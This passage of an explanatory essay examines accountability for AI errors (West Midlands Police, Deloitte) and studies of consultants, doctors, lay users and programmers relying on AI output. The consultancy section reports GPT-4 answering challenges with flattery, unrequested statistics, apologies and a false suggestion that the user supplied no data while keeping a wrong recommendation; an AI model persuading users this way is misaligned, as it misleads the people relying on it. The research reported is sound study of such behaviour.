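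The MPs accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead them. Someone had used Copilot without authorisation, and nobody told him before the January hearing. But other people in the force knew by then, and the MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier. They criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". On 14 January, when Cooke's letter came out, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to The Journal's *UK's West Midlands Police admits ‘mistakes made’*. He stepped down that month.

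### Faults that had little to do with AI

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only the West Ham match to AI. West Midlands Police had said that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had used 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. West Midlands Police had also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into the river. Dutch police knew of only one person who went into the water, a Maccabi supporter whom a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal. West Midlands Police had already read the official Dutch reports that confirm this.

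Cooke's main explanation was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The force consulted police only in the Netherlands, although Maccabi had played elsewhere more recently. It did not consult representatives of the local Jewish community until after recommending the ban. The officer who took handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police threw them away after turning them into an email. Some material in the written report never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

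Forbidding Copilot would have fixed none of this. Automation bias is also a poor explanation for the senior officers' mistakes. Guildford trusted his colleagues, one of whom had trusted Copilot. He did not know that the West Ham match came from a machine, so he can't have trusted one too much.

### Who made the errors and who answered for them

| | Deloitte Australia | West Midlands Police |
|---|---|---|
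| Produced the error | Members of the project team, with ChatGPT and MyAssist | Someone in the force, with Copilot |
| Reviewed it | The project team, which missed some errors; officials, who noticed broken links | The most senior level of the force, which approved the written report |
| Relied on it | The employment department | The safety advisory group; Guildford, in his evidence to MPs |
| Suffered harm | The department, which paid for flawed work; the scholars and judge whose names Deloitte misused | Maccabi's supporters and Birmingham's Jewish community, though AI's share in the ban is unclear |
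| Answered for it | The firm, with an apology and a partial refund; the departing partner; disciplined staff | Guildford, who lost his post; the force, which apologised |

No official finding suggests that Deloitte's false citations led to a penalty for any jobseeker. The investigation of individual police officers came after Guildford left. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), which handles serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, wrote to the committee in August 2026 about its inquiry into officers, staff and the former chief constable.

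### When the institution should answer too

Many employers tell staff that whoever uses AI output answers for it. Deloitte has publicly emphasised that humans must always review what AI produces, according to *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Such a rule is reasonable because the person who typed the request can usually check the answer more easily than anyone else, and is sometimes the only one who knows that AI was involved. In both cases somebody also seems to have broken a rule, since Copilot was unauthorised at West Midlands Police and Deloitte's team did not make the disclosure to the client that its policy required. An employee who conceals AI use despite clear instructions, and who had enough time to check the result, deserves a large share of the blame.

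But the employer's review should catch a false fact whether a person or an AI produced it. A tired analyst can also misread a fixture list and report a football match that never took place. A colleague with no knowledge of AI could have found out in minutes that West Ham had not played Maccabi, or that the books attributed to Crawford were in no library catalogue. If nobody was assigned to check, the institution is at fault as well as the person who made the mistake. The large Illinois law firm that paid most of the sanction for its partner's false citations was in much the same position.

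Deloitte has given two accounts of its review, which imply that different people were responsible. In September it told Finance that staff had reviewed the output in line with its policies and had missed some errors. If so, the process was too weak, and the leaders who designed it bear much of the responsibility. In its letter of apology in October, Deloitte (2025) instead took responsibility for staff not having followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". In that case, the team may have ignored a sound process. Both accounts could be true if the team did one check and skipped another, but the firm would still have to explain why nobody noticed the missing check before the report went out. Pointing to the team's training would not be enough, because attending a course does not prove that someone learned from it. Australian officials were also asking KPMG, another large consultancy,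 about the role of AI in cheating in its exams.

An institution has a stronger duty to check its claims when others will defer to its expertise. Cooke thought the police had argued so forcefully that the safety advisory group had little choice but to agree. The committee was harder on the group, because the events in Amsterdam were on public record and the group could have questioned the police's account of them. That criticism is fair for claims anyone could look up, but less so for police intelligence, which the group could not test.

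Senior people can be responsible for an error they did not know about. Guildford did not know about Copilot when he testified, so he did not meet the epistemic condition for being blamed for a lie. But he had the authority to make his staff find out where the match came from, and a question from MPs had given him a reason to do so. That authority also makes him a poor fit for Elish's moral crumple zone. A prominent departure may also end the inquiry. The Australian senator Barbara Pocock raised this concern about the Deloitte partner, arguing that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. In Britain, separate bodies examined the force's systems and its officers' conduct. Deloitte investigated itself, and Finance asked how independent the investigators were of the project team.

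Refunds avoid many of these difficulties. Rishniw did not need to show which consultant was to blame, because the last payment depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had not delivered one. But the payment schedule determined the size of the refund, which reflected neither the seriousness of the errors nor the cost of correcting them. A refund also helps only the client. In its original *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter document that accompanied the report, Deloitte denied owing a duty of care to anyone except the Australian Government. A jobseeker who suffered because officials relied on a false statement in it would have struggled to sue the firm.

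Disclosure might have prevented some of the trouble. The official who found broken links in July had no reason to suspect invented sources, because Deloitte had not told the department that a chatbot was completing the footnotes. The department already knew about the code analysis, so a general notice that the project used AI would not have helped much. It needed to know which parts of the text the other tools had worked on and whether anyone had checked those parts against the original sources.

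## Consultants and the skill of judging AI answers

Anyone could check Deloitte's citations by looking for the books. Much of a consultant's work is harder to check, because the client is paying for a judgement, such as which brand to invest in. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy, did such work with and without GPT-4, then the most capable LLM.

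### An experiment on 758 consultants

The 758 participants were mostly early in their careers and made up about 7 per cent of BCG's consultants at their level. Serious participation counted towards their annual bonuses. The researchers gave 385 of them a product to develop and the other 373 a business case to solve. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their unaided ability. The researchers then assigned each person at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training with videos and documents on how to prompt it. Without random assignment, the keenest users of AI might have chosen GPT-4, and any difference in results could have come from the people instead of the tool.

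The product group had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and work through 18 tasks, including listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple prompts.

The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands, for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had an hour, a spreadsheet of financial data and a set of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong even when a user gave it the instructions and all the material.

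| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last shoe task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality of the shoe answers, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Chose the right brand for Kleding | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent on the Kleding case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence and persuasiveness of the Kleding note, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

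These figures come from the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Quality on the shoe tasks rose by 30 per cent without training and 34 per cent with it, down from 38 and 42 per cent in the 2023 paper, which used fewer graders. The gain also depends on what graders look for. When design students with experience of footwear rated each shoe idea separately for creativity, the gain was only 12 to 14 per cent.

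On the Kleding case, the consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often, but they finished sooner and wrote more persuasive notes. Graders scoring the notes for coherence did not know which brand was right, and they gave GPT-4 users higher marks even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager who judged the notes by how well they were argued would have been more impressed by the group that made more mistakes. The trained group used less than half of its hour, so the consultants cannot blame a lack of time, as the surveyor with a quota of eight reports a day could.

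The training may have made things worse, but the gap between the trained and untrained groups on the Kleding case is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it could be chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found one clue in the shoe tasks, where they measured how much of GPT-4's text people kept. They counted the character changes needed to turn GPT-4's closest reply into the submitted answer, divided by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means an exact copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, and trained consultants kept more than untrained ones. They may have learned to refine their prompts until the text needed little editing, or the training may have made them trust GPT-4 more, and the data fit both explanations.

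### Weaker and stronger consultants

Among the GPT-4 users in the shoe group, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier unaided task about a new drink improved by 43 per cent, and those in the top half by 17 per cent. Even the bottom half had passed a selective hiring process, since BCG hires only about 1 per cent of applicants. The percentages compare people's scores with their own earlier ones, not with those of the group that had no AI. Some of the gap between the two halves would probably have appeared without GPT-4, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to score closer to the average on the next.

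Results from other experiments differ on who gains most. The journal version cites a study of law exams in which weaker students gained a great deal from AI and stronger ones did worse with it. Among small business owners in Kenya, the stronger ones benefited from AI advice, while the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. This may be because a consultant can often submit an AI-written slogan as it stands, while a business owner has to work out which advice suits the business.

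### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do well a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. Some LLMs of the time produced good product ideas but failed at basic arithmetic, so success at one task was poor evidence about the next. Users could not reliably judge an LLM's ability by what they found hard themselves, as people usually do with colleagues. The LLMs' wrong answers were also plausible, which made it harder for users to learn where the boundary was.

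The experiment only partly supports this idea. It included one task outside the frontier, which the researchers had built to mislead GPT-4, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The researchers had trouble devising a task that consultants would reliably do better than GPT-4. Each consultant worked on only one side of the frontier, either on the shoe or on Kleding, so nobody had to decide which parts of a project to give to GPT-4.

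GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model may well solve the Kleding case. The journal version accepts that a new model can bring any task inside the frontier, but it regrades the answers from 2023 and does not test a newer model. It quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, who thinks models improve most in areas where a computer can verify their answers during training. If he is right, they should improve faster at arithmetic and code than at choosing a brand for a client. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a review of experiments, still found that the benefits of AI tools depend heavily on the task, but it combines existing studies, so it cannot isolate the effect of newer models.

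This evidence suggests that the boundary has moved, but not how much smaller the problem has become. Something similar seems to have happened in the courts, where the errors are now often false accounts of real cases rather than invented cases. Rarer errors could also be harder to catch, since a consultant who has seen fifty good answers has less reason to check the next one. The experiment did not test this, because the consultants on the Kleding case had not first seen GPT-4 do well on the shoe task.

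### How the consultants divided the work

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, later studied how the consultants had worked with GPT-4. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* distinguishes three styles. Fortune (2026) reports that cyborgs, about 60 per cent of the group, used GPT-4 in every part of the task. They gave it roles, broke problems into pieces, objected to its answers and pointed out contradictions. Centaurs, 14 per cent, kept control of the overall problem and used GPT-4 for particular jobs, such as learning about a method or improving their own writing. Self-automators, 27 per cent, handed over nearly the whole task. Their results were quick and polished but lacked depth, according to MIT Sloan, and the researchers suspect that self-automators may make up a larger share of knowledge workers in general.

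These findings don't establish that professionals should work like centaurs or cyborgs, because the consultants chose their own styles and any difference in results could be due to the kind of person who chose each one. The 2023 paper had identified centaurs and cyborgs by looking at people who used GPT-4 and still solved the Kleding case. That cannot show that either style helped, because others may have worked in the same way and failed.

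### Why questioning the model is a poor check

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues examined 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation in the Kleding clothing case. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the study's size at 244. Since 244 consultants had GPT-4 for that case, the 72 are probably those among them who tried to check its recommendation.

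Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that when the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually responded first with more statistics in its favour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies could include large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. If the consultants pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Later replies combined appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. One included the words "You are correct in your assessment"; another included an apology for the confusion and suggested that the user had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

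Stephen Downes objects that the study used an old model, which is fair. His objection that the case may have no correct answer is less convincing, because 84 per cent of the consultants without AI chose the brand that BCG's graders considered right, though agreement among consultants does not prove that they are right. He also thinks that an LLM asked to validate its answer simply imitates people who are challenged. That may well be true, but a fluent defence can mislead a user whether or not the model has anything like an intention to persuade. A bigger problem is that Walsh does not report how many of the 72 gave in to a wrong recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much damage the replies did.

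Even without persuasion, a second answer from the same chat is weak evidence. It comes from a model with the same training, and the first answer is part of its input, so whatever caused an error in the first answer is likely to affect the second. A check is useful only if it tends to give different results for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model's recommendations are right 70 per cent of the time. When asked to double-check, it confirms 95 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Its confirmation then raises the probability that a recommendation is right from 70 to about 71 per cent. An independent source that supports 95 per cent of right recommendations and only 5 per cent of wrong ones would raise it to about 98 per cent.

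The numbers are made up, but Steven Schwartz's experience is a real example of the difference. ChatGPT's assurance to him that *Varghese* was a real case was a check of the first kind, and looking it up in a legal database would have been a check of the second. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects is no better, because it will abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

Questioning a model can still help if it produces something the user can look up, such as a line in the spreadsheet or a passage in an interview. But a recommendation for Kleding could have matched every figure in the spreadsheet and still reached the wrong conclusion, because the decisive details were in the interviews. Users had to read them to notice what the recommendation had left out.

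The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and suggest using separate LLMs as "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. A separate model at least isn't defending its own answer, but it may make the same mistakes if both models were trained on similar text. Steven Feldman's brief went through several AI programs, and none of them removed the invented cases.

### Why juniors are poor guides for their seniors

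Firms often expect younger staff to teach older colleagues about new technology. Roberto (2024) explains that juniors tend to be closer to the work, find it easier to experiment and are more open to new methods. He mentions a well-known study by Stephen Barley in which senior radiologists learned a great deal from junior colleagues. In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), Kate Kellogg and colleagues found that this does not work as well with generative AI. In mid-2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4 on a business problem.

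The interviewers asked what might worry managers about AI and how the juniors would deal with it. The risks included inaccurate output, answers that nobody could explain or that did not fit the client's situation, and complacency among users. The juniors thought these risks were easier to fix than they expected their managers to think, according to SHRM's *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*. But VentureBeat reports that their remedies contradicted what generative AI experts recommended at the time.

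Kellogg and colleagues found three weaknesses in the juniors' remedies, which MIT Sloan calls "novice AI risk mitigation tactics". The juniors had a poor understanding of what the technology could do. They proposed changing people's habits more than changing the system. They also focused on single projects, although some risks need action by the whole firm or by the developer. For example, a project team's agreement to read GPT-4's answers carefully and question it about anything doubtful would have all three weaknesses. It would depend on everyone staying alert and on an LLM's replies being a reliable check, and it would cover only that team.

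Warwick Business School lists measures that go further. A firm can keep a library of prompts that work well for particular tasks and set up a way for staff to report incidents. It can also work with developers to specify what a system must be able to do, assess the data behind it and get misleading outputs corrected. These measures would help with errors that many people run into, but less with a one-off case like Kleding, where someone still has to read the interviews. Working habits matter too, and following the advice to check facts outside the chat would change them.

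The interviews took place within months of GPT-4's release, when few people at any level had much experience with it. The juniors had no technical expertise in AI, and comparing their advice with experts' advice does not show that their managers would have done better. Today's juniors may also know more. But the study still gives seniors a reason not to approve AI-assisted work merely because a junior says the risks are under control.

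### Which abilities the researchers measured

Together, the studies imply that consultants need to choose suitable tasks for AI, check its answers independently and know the subject well enough to notice an error, though the evidence for each is uneven.

In the experiment, using AI on the wrong task lowered consultants' accuracy by 14 percentage points without training and by 24 with a short course in prompting. Knowing how to get a good answer from an LLM therefore seems to be different from knowing when to distrust one. Almost all the consultants who had GPT-4 used it at least once, but the experiment did not measure how well they choose tasks for AI, because the researchers chose the tasks.

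The value of independent checking is mostly inferred. Randazzo and colleagues recorded what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4, but a direct test would assign some people to question the model and others to work through the source material, then compare how many errors each group caught.

The journal version gives more direct evidence on knowledge of the subject. Consultants who had solved the first, unaided case were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the Kleding case right, and those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely. These figures combine people with and without GPT-4, so they show that more able and experienced consultants did better at the case, but not that their ability helped them resist a wrong answer from GPT-4. The authors also caution that the results may differ for more experienced managers, who often sign off the work.

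## Doctors and lay users with AI medical advice

In the Kleding experiment, the consultants had either GPT-4, which tended to get the case wrong, or no AI, so there was no group with reliable AI help for comparison. A trial of doctors in Pakistan provides that comparison, because the researchers offered all of them AI advice and put errors into some of it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025, described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

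### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each vignette, they could use their usual medical resources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which they didn't have to open or follow. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they put deliberate errors into three of the six.

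Three doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the tests proposed next. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

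Those averages include three vignettes for which both groups saw the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap on those was twice as large, about 29 points for the first-choice diagnosis. Assuming the six cases were equally hard, the doctors still got about 60% of the cases with planted errors right, so they often overruled or ignored bad advice.

The training did not make the doctors immune to flawed AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested access to an LLM among 60 trained doctors. KAUST's talk announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) puts the gain at 27.5 points. A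 doctor might therefore lose 14 points to errors in the advice and still do better than with no LLM, but the trials had different participants, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable result.

In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a follow-up that tested a remedy, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors saw recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six vignettes. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated by averaging ratings from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14. Because both groups saw the errors, the trial neither repeats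 nor contradicts the first result.

The trial gives better evidence for using separate LLMs as critics than the consultancy studies did. But the researchers planted the errors, and other LLMs may spot planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves. The doctors also saw two kinds of cue at once, so the trial can't show which one helped.

Showing doctors why an AI made a recommendation may not fully protect them from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

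### Experience and wrong suggestions in mammography

The clearest comparison of novices and experts comes from an older study that did not use an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

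The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were within three points of each other in accuracy, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could hardly have told its novices from its experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

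These figures probably don't carry over directly to a clinic, where a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time would be a poor product. Diagnostic Imaging reports as a limitation that the radiologists never read the images without a suggestion, so they might have made some of the mistakes anyway. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

The radiologists in Dratsch's study mostly faced errors of commission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study of errors of omission, in which the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their expertise.

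### Good advice that made little difference

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is right. At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes describing real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Just over half of the doctors had finished their specialist training, and the rest were residents. The researchers randomly assigned half of the group to have GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The vignettes had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

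The graders used a marking scheme similar to the one in the Pakistani trial. The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 per cent on the same cases.

All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so they did not simply ignore it. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of the gap. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and pasted in the whole case. The doctors received no training, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot once or never before. Algorithm aversion may also have contributed, if doctors saw the right diagnosis on the screen but preferred their own. The scores don't show which of these happened more often.

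GPT-4's lead may also overstate how much better it was at diagnosis. The marking scheme gave points for each finding for or against a diagnosis and nothing for a blank, which favours software that can fill in every box in seconds. GPT-4's score of 92 per cent comes from three runs on six cases, and its lead over doctors without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. Clinicians had already examined the patients and chosen the facts for each vignette. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that an LLM should diagnose patients without a doctor.

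Later trials had more favorable results for doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial clearly showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. Pooled evidence also shows an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis, though its size varies a lot and many of the studies are at risk of bias.

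That result casts doubt on the idea that a human in the loop makes AI safer. If a doctor adds no accuracy on written cases, the argument for involving her has to rest on the work those cases leave out. Someone has to examine the patient, notice when the notes are wrong and answer for the decision, perhaps to a jury that has seen what the AI recommended. Most randomised studies test none of this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same criticism of static vignettes and instead reports a test of a voice-based assistant during simulated consultations.

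### Where lay users lost the right answer

Matthias imagined a diagnostic program for places with no expert to check it. Millions of people now use chatbots in roughly that way to ask about their symptoms at home. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Most people did two scenarios, which gave 600 answers for each group.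 A list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one that a separate panel of four doctors considered relevant.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Somewhere in the conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

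The first drop happened because the LLMs received less information about the case and sometimes misinterpreted what they received. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information the LLM needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left little room for another answer. The LLMs also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

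The second drop happened even though the right condition was on the screen. The LLMs named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of them were right. The users' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were right, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition. But users also had little basis for choosing, and one explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

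The people without an LLM did better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of the LLM users. Having an LLM made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right action, which they did in 43 per cent of cases overall. Better communication would have had a limited effect on this, since the LLMs alone chose the right action in 56 per cent of cases. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

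The participants were healthy and received £2.25 each for imagining an illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic. The LLMs date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help real users. When they replaced the participants with an LLM acting as the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have greatly overestimated how well it worked for people.

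In a consultation, the doctor is responsible for asking about symptoms the patient doesn't think to mention. A chatbot user has no one to do that and often can't know what her first message left out. It would be harsh to blame her for the result, even if the terms of service tell her to see a doctor. The developer can much more easily find out how such conversations go wrong, because it can test the chatbot with thousands of people before release.

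### Polyp detection with the AI switched off

Doctors who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, the clinics had image-recognition software (not an LLM) that marks suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Across 20 randomised trials, such software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, by about 8 percentage points.

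The clinics switched the software on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on switched-off days in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience, so they had already learned to work unaided.

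The clinics were taking part in a trial that randomly decided which patients had AI, which shows what the software does while it is on. To find out how it affects doctors, researchers would have to randomly choose some doctors to start using it and others to wait, then compare how both groups perform without it. This study had no doctors who waited, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

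The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. More of them were also men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could only adjust for what the clinics had recorded. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics introduced it. He suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. Tired or hurried doctors would probably find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI before.

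Other experts accepted the result more readily. A commentary published with the study, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, published a reply that drew on research into automation bias. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also published a reply.

Even if the AI caused the fall, deskilling may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and searched less actively on days without it. That would be a change in attention, and it might disappear after a few weeks of working unaided. Harm to patients is also uncertain, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

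Whether the loss matters depends on how often doctors will have to work without the AI. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2025), one expert notes that some people would not care as long as more cancers are found, while others would worry about a biased AI repeating its mistakes on a massive scale without supervision. The second concern is a good one, because a doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided is a weak check on software that misses them. A clinic that relies on her to catch the software's errors would be depending on a skill that the software may be weakening.

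### What medical expertise protects against

An expert can form her own opinion and compare the AI's answer with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the response of an AI system that retrieves and cites medical texts. They judged whether each citation supported the response and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time, since the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without the AI.

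In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. Their knowledge protected them well against wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but much less against those that seemed to have a source. Lawyers have a similar problem when an AI tool cites a real decision and misdescribes it, although these doctors had read the source and still changed their minds.

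The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations. Some wrong answers may have been convincing enough that doctors would have accepted them without a source. The advice also came from Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest current model.

Expertise also affects who benefits from AI. In a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. Taken with the mammography results, this puts hospitals in a difficult position, because junior doctors have the most to gain from AI but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. Having them write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's would at least give them something to compare it with, and would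 keep them in practice.

A careful doctor need not avoid AI. In the dermatology study, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's response and abandoned 23 right ones, so consulting it fixed more errors than it introduced. As such tools improve, refusing to consult them may become hard to defend as good practice.

Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that automation bias can decrease when people feel accountable for their own decisions. If so, holding doctors responsible for AI-assisted diagnoses has a practical benefit as well as a moral justification. But accountability only helps if the doctor is able to check the AI's advice. The doctors in the Pakistan trial had about twelve minutes for each case and no other patients waiting. The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives to work fast as factors that can worsen automation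 bias in real clinics. Hospital managers control most of these, so they should share responsibility when a rushed doctor follows bad advice.

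## Programmers, their speed estimates and the review of AI-written code

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers misjudged whether AI saved them time. Programmers should be good judges of this because they can time their work, whereas doctors seldom find out quickly whether an AI's advice helped them.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

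Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, at about two hours each, and reported how long they had spent.

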